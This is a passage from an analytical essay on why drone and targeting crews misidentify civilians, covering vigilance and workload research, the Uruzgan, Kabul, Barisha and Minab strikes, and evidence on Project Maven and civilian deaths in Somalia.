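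Training doesn't seem to remove the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found it in people who had just learned the job, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports it in trained radiologists and in drivers looking out for hazards. Nearly all the evidence comes from letters and shapes on a screen, X-rays of bags and medical images. The effect also appears when the items drift across the screen, so it very likely applies to drone video, but any estimate of its size there would be a guess.

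The shift in threshold could well be smaller for drone crews, because they seldom find out whether they were right. In the combined data, the threshold shifted much more when people learned the correct answer after every search, presumably because they were repeatedly told that there had been no target.

Without feedback, the error can reverse when people are sorting things rather than searching for them. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and others in which, as one category gradually became rarer, people widened it to include items they had earlier left out. A crew searching a hillside for any sign of people is doing something like the baggage task. If the same crew is sorting villagers into hostile and not hostile, and hostile men have become scarce, it might start to accept weaker signs of hostility. Extending this laboratory result to villagers is very speculative,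 but if it holds, a quiet month could produce more false alarms as well as more misses.

### Several videos at once

Armed forces would like each analyst to watch more video. Mobility Engineering's *Dynamically Managing Task Allocation Between Humans and Machines in Surveillance Operations* describes research for the US Air Force on software that would take tasks away from an analyst who showed signs of overload. The researchers expected watching several feeds at once to increase workload and fatigue. They tested the software in simulation rather than on people.

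In one experiment in *Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Carretta, Patzek and colleagues, 2009), 24 Air Force employees looked for military targets in one-minute clips from a small drone. In another, 18 employees watched five-minute simulated videos of city streets, each with 250 parked vehicles, and had to find the ten with an open tailgate.

| | One video | Two videos | Four videos |
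|---|---|---|---|
| Real footage: targets found | about 75% | about 75% | about 75% |
| Real footage: false alarms per person | 1.4 | 2.2 | 4.8 |
| Simulated streets: targets found | 97.5% | 96.0% | 90.8% |
| Simulated streets: workload, out of 100 | 11 | 23 | 56 |

In the real footage, people raised 3.5 times as many false alarms with four videos as with one, but they also had four times as much footage to watch, so the rate per video did not rise. The steady hit rate is weak evidence that detection did not suffer, because each person saw only about four targets in each condition and a modest fall could have gone unnoticed.

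The result from the simulated streets is clearer. One person watching four videos found about 36 of 40 targets and missed nearly four. Four people watching one video each would have missed one in total. But an officer short of analysts could still prefer to assign four videos to one person, who would then find about 36 targets instead of ten, which is why people keep proposing it.

Marking likely targets on the screen didn't help. People with no marks found 95.2% of the targets, and people with marks on 90% of them found 94.4%. But there was little room for improvement, and each group had only six people. Carretta and colleagues also point out that the marks were visual, so people still had to scan all four videos to see them.

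In a further experiment with real footage, shrinking the videos to fit more on a screen raised false alarms from 1.9 to 3.3 among people watching four videos. They found 68% of targets at either size.

### How many drones one person can handle

Software can now fly a drone along a route with little help, which suggests that one person could run a large number of them. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010), in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, review the research on this, including a measure called fan-out, the number of robots that one person can keep busy:

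fan-out = activity time / interaction time

Activity time is how long a robot stays usefully active for each spell of attention, and interaction time is how long that spell takes. If a drone flies for ten minutes on 40 seconds of attention, one person can in theory run 15. If somebody also has to judge its video, and each drone then needs five minutes of attention in every ten, the number drops to two. Better autopilots can't restore the original number, because they reduce only the time spent on flying.

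Experiments with experienced military drone operators had similar results. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (2016), Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues first had five operators check engine, communications and other readings from several drones. With a paper checklist, the operators were exhausted after less than an hour of monitoring five drones. When the display showed a single warning icon for each drone, they could manage about 15.

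The researchers then gave ten operators three video feeds and asked them to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Software did most of the navigation. Seven operators gave up before the four-minute scenarios ended.

Later, lone operators coped with three drones watching one building when they had extra tools, such as a camera that cycled through a list of places automatically. They missed 3% of the vehicles that left, compared with 1% for teams of three without the tools. But the teams reported 25% of vehicles more than once, compared with 8% for the lone operators, and took 13 minutes to settle into the job instead of three and a half. Duplicate reports waste time and may lead a commander to count one truck as two. With four drones, some lone operators ignored one of them.

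Other estimates of how many drones one operator can handle vary widely because the jobs differ. Chen and colleagues cite a model in which an operator who only approves weapon releases becomes overloaded at 13 drones. They also cite an experiment with four, six and eight drones in which the number of targets affected perceived workload more than the number of drones did. An estimate therefore means little unless we also know how often the operator has to make a judgment.

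Automating movement is still worth doing. In a simulated search, people who both steered ground robots and worked their cameras found more victims with eight robots than with four, but fewer with twelve than with eight. The researchers thought that automating navigation would help more than improving target recognition. However, their participants had to steer, and a drone operator whose aircraft already follows its own route has less steering work to automate.

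Moving between feeds itself takes time and attention. In one simulated game, switching tasks slowed people's responses by several seconds. In another experiment, people monitoring an aerial and a ground vehicle often failed to notice when a target they had already found moved on the map, especially if something else flashed at that moment. An operator who looks back at a feed after ten seconds may likewise assume that the man beside the truck is the same man who was there before.

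### A narrow and delayed picture

Zooming in shows more detail but less ground. The zoomed-in camera from the earlier examples covers a strip 35 metres wide at 1 kilometre, or about 700 square metres in a frame. A square kilometre contains about 1,400 areas that size, and looking at each for five seconds would take two hours. People compare the view to looking through a drinking straw. A crew can see a man's hands clearly and not know that a school is emptying 50 metres away.

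Height involves a similar trade-off when a camera has a fixed lens. *Determining Human Perceptual Envelope in Fixed Wing UAV Surveillance* describes how targets look larger at low altitude but leave the screen sooner. Carretta's small drone flew at about 11 metres a second, so 35 metres of ground would pass in about three seconds. In Carretta's real footage, how long a target stayed in view correlated strongly (0.70) with how often people found it.

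A second camera can help operators keep track of a vehicle. Porat and colleagues had operators follow a vehicle through a city with one drone or with a linked pair. Many of those with the pair chose a wide view on one drone and a close view on the other. At least one of the pair's cameras was locked on to the vehicle 42% of the time, compared with 31% for a single drone. This gain doesn't necessarily mean that the operators performed better, because two cameras have two chances of a clear view. Each time operators lost the vehicle, they had to pick it out again from among several similar ones.

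People may not use a wide view even when they have one. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had both a close, immersive view and an overview, but fixated on the close view and neglected what the overview showed.

Video sent by satellite also arrives late. A geostationary satellite is about 36,000 kilometres up, so a signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to go up and down, and an operator who moves the camera waits at least half a second to see the result. Processing the video adds to the delay. If the total delay is two seconds, a car at 50 kilometres an hour moves 28 metres in that time, which is most of the width of the zoomed-in picture. This makes it harder to keep a moving target in view, but it hardly affects a judgement about a parked truck unless someone approaches the truck during the delay.

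### Speed against accuracy

Deciding sooner usually means deciding on less evidence. Signal detection theory gives a simple version of the cost. If each independent look at a man provides a d′ of 1, then *n* looks provide a d′ of √*n*. With the threshold halfway between the averages for fighters and civilians, accuracy rises like this:

| Independent looks | d′ | Correct for each group |
|---|---|---|
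| 1 | 1 | 69% |
| 4 | 2 | 84% |
| 9 | 3 | 93% |
| 16 | 4 | 98% |

Cutting the number of looks at a target from 16 to nine lowers accuracy by five percentage points, and cutting it from four to one lowers accuracy by 15. A deadline therefore reduces accuracy most when the decision was already quick. A look counts only if it adds new information, so staring at the same blurred frame for a minute is still one look, while waiting for a man to turn round may count as several.

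Chen and colleagues report an experiment with airline-style flying tasks in which pilots under time pressure decided faster but less accurately, because they relied on the most obvious cues and left others unused. In another, pilots short of time often failed to spot conflicts in a plan before giving the automation their consent, particularly when the automation did more than they expected. Both experiments tested decisions about aircraft systems and flight plans rather than about who was hostile.

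Haste doesn't always reduce accuracy. In the earlier shoot/don't-shoot test, people threatened with an electric shock decided sooner but told friend from foe just as well. They may already have had all the evidence each picture could give. How much a deadline reduces accuracy depends on whether waiting would have brought better evidence.

The effect of a slow response also depends on the software's default. A slow operator lets a false alarm through if the software acts unless someone objects, and causes a miss if it waits for approval. Chen and colleagues describe a four-drone simulation in which people wrongly destroyed more targets when the software acted unless vetoed than when less was automated.

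### Minutes per target

US forces struck 1,000 or more targets on the first day of the war in Iran. The number of people who reviewed those targets is not public. If there were 20 reviewers, ten on each of two 12-hour shifts, they would have had 20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes in total, or about 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets.

Fourteen minutes sounds tolerable, but it assumes that reviewers do nothing else and that each target needs only one of them.

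| Assumption | Reviewer's time per item |
|---|---|
| 1,000 targets, one reviewer each, no breaks | 14.4 minutes |
| Breaks, meals and handovers take a quarter of the shift | 10.8 minutes |
| Two people check each target independently | 7.2 minutes |
| Reviewers reject three candidates for every one they approve | 3.6 minutes |
| All three of these together | 1.4 minutes |

Targets also don't arrive evenly. If half of the 1,000 came in during six hours, the ten people on duty would have seven minutes for each, even with no breaks. At the later average of about 340 strikes a day, the same 20 people would have 42 minutes for each.

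If planners had vetted a target before the war, a reviewer only had to check that nothing had changed. That check can be quick and still useful, provided the reviewer looks at a recent picture. Compressed planning is also an issue in the strike on the school in Minab.

When time is short, reviewers are most likely to skip the checks that rarely change the answer, such as looking up a building's history or waiting for the drone to fly over again. They will usually see no harm from this, because most targets would have passed those checks anyway.

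### Fatigue and strain

Crews on long missions commonly change every eight hours or so, which limits physical tiredness but does much less to maintain attention. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a 15% fall in target detection within 30 minutes of a monotonous task. Even an operator who starts a shift fresh could go through the worst of that decline early in the shift. Handovers also carry risk, as they did on USS Gettysburg. Night work probably reduces attention further, since loss of sleep impairs sustained attention in general.

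Boredom can be tiring even when the work is light. The students in Wohleber's experiment rated their workload at only about 36 out of 100, but their engagement dropped sharply over the two hours. Wohleber et al. write that drone operators commonly report the same thing about long missions.

Psychological strain is harder to connect to mistakes. Crews may watch a man with his children for weeks, see him killed, stay to count the dead, and then drive home to their own families. That is reason enough to look after them, whether or not it affects how they label targets. Someone who has seen a strike go wrong might become more careful, or might become numb and stop looking closely.

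Wohleber's students, none of whom had watched anyone die, provide a little evidence from a much milder kind of distress. The more distressed students left more pictures unexamined. They were also less accurate than the others when the software was unreliable, but slightly more accurate when it was reliable. The students rated their feelings after the task, so doing badly may have caused the distress.

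### Expectation, rank and troops in danger

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and to read unclear evidence as support. Using a briefing is reasonable, but it can trigger this bias. Suppose good intelligence gives a 50% chance that the men by the truck are planting a bomb. They then dig in full view of the neighbours, which is, say, twice as common among farmers as among bombers. The crew should lower the chance to 33%. If the crew instead sees the openness as a clever disguise, and assumes it is twice as common among bombers, they will raise the chance to 67% on the same video.

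The search experiments show how easily expectations change people's thresholds for reporting a target. In one described by Caruso and colleagues, researchers falsely told observers that some of their correct "no target" answers had been misses, and the observers became readier to report targets. In others, a short period of frequent targets and feedback had the same effect, which lasted into the next period, when targets were rare again. A crew told "the last shift missed a bomb team here" would presumably react similarly, as would a crew that had just come from a battle to watch a quiet village.

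People also stick with a plan after the facts have changed. In a flight simulation reviewed by Chen and colleagues, pilots noticed only about 30% of the changes that should have made them revise their route, and they kept to the old plan most when they had an unreliable automated aid. Missing a change is slightly different from explaining it away, but it has a similar result for the crew.

Deference to rank can keep a crew from correcting a first impression. An analyst who thinks that the "rifle" is a shovel may hesitate to type this after a colonel has called the men armed, and the silence then looks like agreement. The Navy's complaint about a lack of "forceful backup" on the Gettysburg shows that armed forces recognise the problem. It is unknown how often deference changes a drone crew's label, because the log doesn't include doubts that nobody typed.

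When troops are in danger, drone crews face a pressure that no laboratory has reproduced. A patrol leader on the radio may know things that the camera can't show, so deferring to him is often right. But he is also frightened, and the crew will have to live with the result if it hesitates and his soldiers die. This can lower the crew's threshold for judging someone hostile, even when the video shows nothing new. The crew that watched a convoy in Uruzgan in 2010 was under this pressure.

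## What investigations of real misidentifications found

The Uruzgan convoy is the best-documented case of a drone crew mistaking civilians for fighters, because the US Army released a transcript of what the crew said to each other and over the radio. Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, writes that no other operation by an armed drone crew is public in such detail.

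### Uruzgan, February 2010

At three in the morning on 21 February 2010, a US Special Forces team and 30 Afghan soldiers and police landed near Khod, a village in southern Afghanistan, to look for a Taliban bomb factory. The villagers had gone, and in intercepted radio calls, insurgents were being told to prepare an attack. A few miles to the north, a gunship crew found vehicles driving towards the village. The crew couldn't establish that the vehicles were hostile, and left soon after half past five when the gunship ran low on fuel.

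A Predator drone, flown by a crew in Nevada, took over. Imagery analysts in Florida watched the same video and sent comments by text chat. The pilot reported by radio to an air controller who worked beside the ground team's commander. The information in the table comes from Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay based on the Army's investigation file.

| Time | What people saw on the video | What the crew made of it |
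|---|---|---|
| 05:34 | A man with a possible rifle | The crew start to call the passengers "military-aged males" |
| 05:38 | Two children, according to the analysts | The pilot reports "two possible children" |
| 05:41 | A scuffle in the back of a truck | The pilot reports the "potential use of human shields" |
| 06:17 | The passengers stop to pray | The crew take this as a sign that they are Taliban |
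| 07:10 | The vehicles drive west; the analysts think they are leaving | The crew think they may be circling round to attack |
| About 07:30 | Two possible children | The pilot reports "early teens", then "only one adolescent" |

The analysts had written "two children", and the pilot added "possible". He had complained to his crew that the analysts were quicker to report children than rifles. Meanwhile, reports of weapons were losing the same qualifier. At 05:36, two minutes after the first report of a possible rifle, a headquarters in Kandahar logged 43 to 55 people "carrying weapons". About an hour later, a helicopter pilot on his way to help repeated that there were 35 to 50 Taliban and trucks with heavy weapons.

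The crew were not solely responsible for the increase in the children's reported ages. The sensor operator guessed that they were about 12, and the analysts accepted this and then reduced the number of children to one. The air controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon is just as dangerous as an adult. That is true, but the analysts had reported a child helping to load a car, not one holding a rifle.

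Nobody watching the drone's video had noticed any women. At about half past seven, the pilot passed on a count of 21 men and no women. One of the women later recalled that both men and women had got out of the cars to pray. The drone was using its infrared camera at the time, so the colours of their clothes didn't show.

During the morning, the crew thought they saw three rifles, and Holder reports that the analysts agreed. There were no weapons in the vehicles. The drone was flying at about 14,000 feet (4.3 kilometres). At that distance, a rifle 5 centimetres thick would be less than a pixel wide on the zoomed-in camera from the earlier examples. The analysts' agreement was not independent confirmation, because both teams were interpreting the same few pixels.

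The crew also counted the lack of visible weapons against the passengers. The infrared picture showed cold patches on the passengers' chests, and the pilot said that people hid weapons under their clothes to prevent identification. Later, when the passengers got out and no rifles appeared, the crew assumed the rifles were still in the vehicles. Failing to see a weapon ought to have lowered the crew's suspicion. Suppose the group was initially as likely to be fighters as villagers, and that three hours of watching would reveal a rifle in 80% of groups of fighters but only 20% of groups of villagers. Seeing no rifle would then lower the chance that the group were fighters from 50% to 20%.

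The vehicles remained under suspicion after they changed direction. While they drove towards Khod, they looked like reinforcements. Shortly before seven, two fighter jets flew over and the vehicles turned west. The air controller thought they could be trying either to outflank his team or to avoid it. The analysts checked a digital map and wrote that the convoy was "too far away from blue forces to be flanking", but the pilot never passed this on. When an investigator later asked the controller whether the convoy could have done anything to prevent the attack, he answered that it could have "travelled north".

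The pilot told investigators that he had made "the most conservative call", meaning the one safest for the troops. One investigator, a former brigade commander, had always taken "conservative" to mean not firing. In terms of the earlier formula, the pilot was thinking only about the harm from a miss, and the investigator about the harm from a false alarm.

People outside the crew had chances to correct the mistake. The ground commander had asked for helicopters as a precaution, but the helicopter crews believed that a 12-man team was about to be overrun. At the Kandahar headquarters, the officer on duty overnight had been in the job for three weeks and did not wake his superiors. A more experienced officer took over at about 07:35, saw that the vehicles were moving away from Khod, and fetched a military lawyer. He saw no reason to hurry, because the ground commander had said he would wait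 for the vehicles to come close.

At 08:46 the helicopters destroyed all three vehicles, 21 kilometres from the village. The crews stopped firing after the first salvo because they saw brightly coloured clothing, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*. Someone reported women in the wreckage within six minutes and children within 25. Village elders named 23 dead, while the Army's investigators counted 15 or 16.

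Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* describes the passengers as men looking for work in Iran, students going back to university, shopkeepers, mechanics, and families travelling to see doctors or relatives. They were Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban had persecuted, and they had travelled together in the dark because they feared the Taliban. Their precautions looked to the crew like those of an armed group.

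Major General Timothy McHale led the Army's investigation. He found that the ground commander didn't clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going, and that the drone crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was harmless (summarised in U.S. Forces Afghanistan, *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings*, 2010). He also blamed the command posts for failing to analyse the situation. The commander of US forces in Afghanistan reprimanded four officers and admonished two junior ones.

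According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), McHale found that the crew led the ground commander to believe the vehicles contained only armed insurgents. The transcript supports a slightly less harsh judgement, because the pilot told the air controller at least twice that children might be present. But he weakened the reports of children when he passed them on, and he left out the analysts' doubt about the flanking manoeuvre.

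McHale found no breach of the law of war or the rules of engagement, which Holder considers the most important part of the case. The crew needed to see weapons, men of fighting age and a threatening movement to justify a strike, and he argues that they searched the video for those things without seriously asking whether the passengers might be civilians. The transcript supports his account of what the crew looked for, but it is weaker evidence of why, since a crew that sincerely feared for the troops would have looked for the same things. Holder also warns that a single case can't show how other crews behave.

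### Kabul, August 2021

The crews in Kabul had more time and more aircraft. On 26 August 2021, ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians in an attack at the airport, where US forces were evacuating people. Over the next few days, commanders received more than 60 reports of further threats, several of which mentioned a white Toyota Corolla.

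At 8:52 a.m. on 29 August, a white Corolla arrived at a compound that up to six Reaper drones were watching because of its suspected links to ISIS-K. The drones followed the car for eight hours. At 4:53 p.m., one fired a missile at it, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

The table draws on a briefing from U.S. Central Command (2021) and on Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*.

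| What the cameras showed | How the strike team read it | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| A white Corolla at the watched compound | The car in the warnings | An aid worker's car |
| Somebody hands over a bag | A bag like the one in the airport bombing | A laptop bag from Ahmadi's boss |
| A stop at another compound | Part of the plot | The aid organisation's office |
| Men load large containers into the boot | Explosives | Water for Ahmadi's home |
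| A man walks up to the parked car | A co-conspirator | Ahmadi's cousin, a former US military contractor |
| A large fireball after the missile hits | Proof of explosives in the car | Probably a propane tank |

None of the first five was strong evidence. Corollas are the most common cars in Afghanistan. Suppose Kabul had 100,000 cars and one carried a bomb. If one car in ten was a white Corolla, and the attackers were certain to use one, then seeing that a car was a white Corolla would raise the chance that it carried the bomb from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000.

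Nearly all the suspicion therefore came from the car's stop at the watched compound. General Kenneth McKenzie, who headed Central Command, insisted that the compound was "very definitely" associated with ISIS-K, because militants fired rockets from there less than a day later. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, thought the intelligence was probably sound but that people had wrongly linked it to "that house and that car", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Just Security cites New York Times reporting that the military still didn't know where the building mentioned in the intelligence was.

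Once the team suspected Ahmadi, each new sighting seemed to confirm that he was dangerous. Watching longer usually improves accuracy, but here it gave the team more ordinary actions to misread. A note at around 11:20 that an ISIS-K leader was dropping off supplies must have looked convincing because men had just unloaded bags and jugs from the Corolla, but in a city of several million people, someone is unloading a car at almost any minute.

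McKenzie told reporters that "this was not a rushed strike", but in the same briefing he said the team had been under extreme time pressure and unable to establish a pattern of life. Both descriptions are fair for different parts of the decision. The team had eight hours to study the car. But the missile struck two minutes after Ahmadi drove into his family's courtyard at 4:51, so the team had hardly any time to study the courtyard, where the victims were.

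That was also the last good chance to stop the strike. Said found that video from two minutes before the launch showed a child at the compound, though he thought it "100 percent not obvious" to anyone who wasn't looking for it. He later told the New York Times that two children and four adults were in view by nine seconds before the launch. Just Security calls his view of the missed children remarkably generous, and asks why nobody trained for the job was looking for them. Somebody should have been checking, since commanders believed the courtyard was clear of civilians, although it's easy to find a child in a recording when you know one is there.

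Just Security, citing CNN and the New York Times, says that CIA analysts had signs that children were present, but that their warning didn't reach the operators before the launch. The analysts weren't in the same place as the strike team. Air & Space Forces Magazine adds that the teams supporting the drones could give the strike team extra context only through a secure chat. The strike team also didn't know that one of Ahmadi's stops was an aid office, although US forces had been in Kabul for twenty years and could have had the address on a list of protected sites.

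Said interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. He blamed "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns", and found no criminal negligence or violation of law, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). The Air Force kept the full report secret. Said repeatedly warned against drawing conclusions about the whole drone programme from this strike, because it was a hurried act of self-defence. That seems too cautious, since crews with more time can also mistake a water container for a bomb.

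Military leaders first said a second explosion showed that the car had contained explosives, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff called the strike "righteous". They changed their account after journalists traced Ahmadi's movements, interviewed his colleagues and consulted explosives experts. If the strike had happened in a remote valley, the military might have recorded the propane tank's explosion as proof that the crew had been right, and the mistake would have gone unnoticed.

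### Barisha, October 2019

Investigators did not report that detection software had picked out the targets in either Uruzgan or Kabul. One of the few known cases in which software found people who then died occurred in Barisha, a village in north-western Syria, in October 2019, when US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most of the surveillance aircraft had their cameras on the compound. Three men were driving through the village about 300 metres away.

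Maven, the Pentagon's recognition software, detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the three men, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat survived but lost his right arm. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press and had stopped for coffee. The military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an NPR investigation but never released the results, Shabibi reports.

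Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. If her account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle that people had overlooked. It didn't classify the men inside as fighters. The commander must have inferred that they were from something else, perhaps only from the vehicle's movement close to a raid at night. Nobody has published what he saw or how long he had to look.

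A better detector can therefore lead to more false alarms even if it never makes a mistake. Suppose human observers would find ten civilian vehicles around a series of raids, and commanders would wrongly judge one in ten to be hostile, resulting in one mistaken attack. If software finds another ten and commanders misjudge the same share, there will be two. The same software might also save soldiers by finding vehicles that do contain fighters, so this isn't a reason to switch it off. But a commander could easily feel that a vehicle the software found had been trying to slip past.

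The evidence for this case is more limited than for Uruzgan or Kabul. The military rejected Barakat's account, and without the second review outsiders can't see what evidence it had. Manson's reporting is the only source for the claim about Maven.

### Minab, February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, US forces hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, with Tomahawk cruise missiles. The error came from outdated records rather than from a drone crew misreading what people were doing. Planners chose a fixed site that the records still listed as part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

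The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that UN and Iranian officials put the total at 168 or more.

The building had once been inside the base. Livingstone cites an Amnesty International analysis that dated the wall separating the building from the base to between 2013 and 2016. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The labels "building" and "former military site" would both have been correct, but to classify the site properly, somebody had to notice that its use had changed.

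In 2019 an analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database from which planners draw targets. The warning stayed there for about seven years, where the planners wouldn't see it. This resembles the analysts' message in Uruzgan that never reached the forces on the ground, except that no individual decided to withhold this warning.

Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation anonymously described the rest of the process to the Los Angeles Times. Staff entered the site into Maven along with other candidates, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. In past wars, staff took hours to list proposed targets and work out how each served the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven reduced much of that work to several minutes. The White House wanted an overwhelming opening assault, so there was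 little time to do any checks that the faster process had skipped.

Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag out-of-date or inconsistent intelligence. The officials couldn't explain why. If staff took the absence of a warning to mean that the record was sound, they made the kind of error of omission that laboratory experiments have largely failed to measure. People who believe that software checks the dates have less reason to check them. But nobody has shown that the people who handled this target thought that way.

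A Palantir spokesperson said that the company was not responsible for the data that went into Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had failed. Two people who knew the contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said that users often come to expect things of such tools that the contracts don't promise. Palantir may well be right about the contract, but that doesn't settle whether it told users clearly enough what the software wouldn't do.

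The Pentagon had also cut about 90% of the staff on its teams for preventing civilian harm, and the team at Central Command had gone from ten people to one. None of them reviewed the school before the strike, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve them in planning. Such a review was routine but not required, and the officials couldn't say whether it would have caught the mistake. Mapping the civilians around a target seems like a good way to find a school, but a reviewer who relied on the same database might have missed it too.

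At first, officials blamed "human error in wartime" and thought new technology was an unlikely cause, according to a March New York Times report quoted in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). The later account doesn't really contradict this, since people failed to update the record years before Maven used it, and the software seems to have passed on what the record contained. But the officials in the later account also thought that some staff had relied on Maven too much. A faster system also gives people less time to notice an old error in a database before somebody uses the entry.

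United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to regard the strike as a war crime. They concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment on their report. Its own investigation began in March and had been nearly complete for several months, according to the officials, but the Pentagon hadn't released it when they spoke. Most of what is known about the decision still comes from anonymous sources.

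### How often misidentification causes the harm

These four cases are famous partly because so many people died or because journalists investigated them. They can't show what share of civilian deaths comes from misidentification.

The best published estimate of how often misidentification causes civilian harm probably comes from the New York Times, which in 2021 obtained more than 1,300 of the Pentagon's assessments of reported civilian harm in Iraq and Syria and visited dozens of the sites. The military listed misidentification as a cause in only about 4% of cases. The reporters found that it was a major factor in 17% of the incidents at the sites they visited, and that those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries there. The sites weren't a random sample, but the gap suggests that investigators who review the crew's video without visiting the site may repeat the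 crew's mistake.

Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports on an investigation, backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism, that found US and coalition operations had killed or wounded at least 3,336 civilians in those countries between 2007 and May 2025. The investigation reviewed 884 air operations, left out disputed incidents and used the lowest estimates. It gives no figure for the share of casualties caused by misidentification, but Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official who worked on civilian protection, said that failures to identify civilians contributed to many of the deaths.

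His phrase covers two errors. In one, the crew classifies a civilian as a fighter and aims at him. In the other, they identify a fighter but don't notice the family in the next room. In the Kabul strike, the team made both errors, misjudging Ahmadi and overlooking the children. Researchers who sort deaths by cause must choose a category for such a case, so two careful counts of the same strikes could produce quite different percentages.

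Many misidentifications never enter the records as mistakes. On 1 April 2018, a US strike near El Buur in Somalia killed a woman and a child. The next day, US Africa Command announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. It admitted the two deaths a year later, The Intercept (2019) reported. Until then, an official tally of errors would have counted the woman and child as correct hits. A Pentagon investigation later found that the strike team had followed standard procedures, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023).

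By early 2020, Africa Command still acknowledged only those two civilian casualties from hundreds of air strikes and commando missions in Somalia. According to The Intercept (2020), its internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alone, which alleged that at least 18 civilians had been killed or wounded. Some of the allegations may have been false, because local people can mistake who fired a missile and armed groups have a reason to call their dead civilians. The true number of misidentifications probably lies between the official count and the allegations.

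### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi also tried to find out whether Maven changed the number of civilian deaths in Somalia. In an analysis published by Airwars and The Intercept in November 2026, he compared the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017 with the two years after. The first two rows and the last come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the analysis, and the third is derived from them.

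| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, but there were also 2.4 times as many strikes. If the average number of deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths can be attributed to more strikes, and about 19 to more deaths per strike.

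Even the rise in the share of harmful strikes could be partly luck. The share rose from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31). If the true risk hadn't changed, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large roughly a quarter of the time.

The rules for strikes also changed in 2017, shortly before Maven arrived, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike wouldn't harm civilians. The new rules were looser, and officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes. In terms of signal detection theory, the administration lowered the threshold, which would be expected to produce more strikes and more false alarms even without new software. Because the change came before December 2017, some months of the "before" period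 already fell under the new rules, which makes the effects of the rules and the software even harder to separate.

But adjusting for the number of strikes could hide some of Maven's effect. Maven was meant to find more targets and speed up attacks on them. If it did, some of those 35 deaths resulted from the software, although it made no individual strike more dangerous.

The longer record of strikes suggests that policy mattered more. The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* gives these totals:

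| President | Air strikes in Somalia | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Obama, eight years | 48 | 6 |
| Trump, first term | 219 | 55 |
| Biden, four years | 51 | 13 |
| Trump, second term, under a year and a half | At least 190 | Over 125 |

Strikes fell by about three-quarters under President Biden, when the military was using Maven more widely than before, then rose again when Trump returned. This suggests that Maven wasn't the main cause of the increase, but it isn't conclusive, because the Pentagon hasn't disclosed how much its forces relied on the software over Somalia in any of these years. Kraus also reports that special operators in Somalia disconnected the first version, so it can't have caused many strikes.

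The death counts are also hard to compare. The minimum for the four years that Shabibi compared is 104 (25 + 79). Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page from 2025, gives a range of 91 to 167 for all the years since 2007, so its minimum for the entire campaign is lower than the new minimum for four years of it. This may be because the archived figure covers only strikes that the US declared or probably carried out, while the new analysis covers alleged ones. If so, the result depends quite heavily on which allegations are counted. A change in who keeps the records can also alter the numbers, and another organisation, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, gathered much of the information from before 2019.

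Shabibi acknowledges the changes in the rules, and writes that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in civilian harm while the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. The headline in The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, is accurate but could lead readers to assume that AI caused the rise. The figures are consistent with his more modest claim that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. They are equally consistent with the possibility that Maven prevented a few deaths but looser rules caused more deaths than it prevented.

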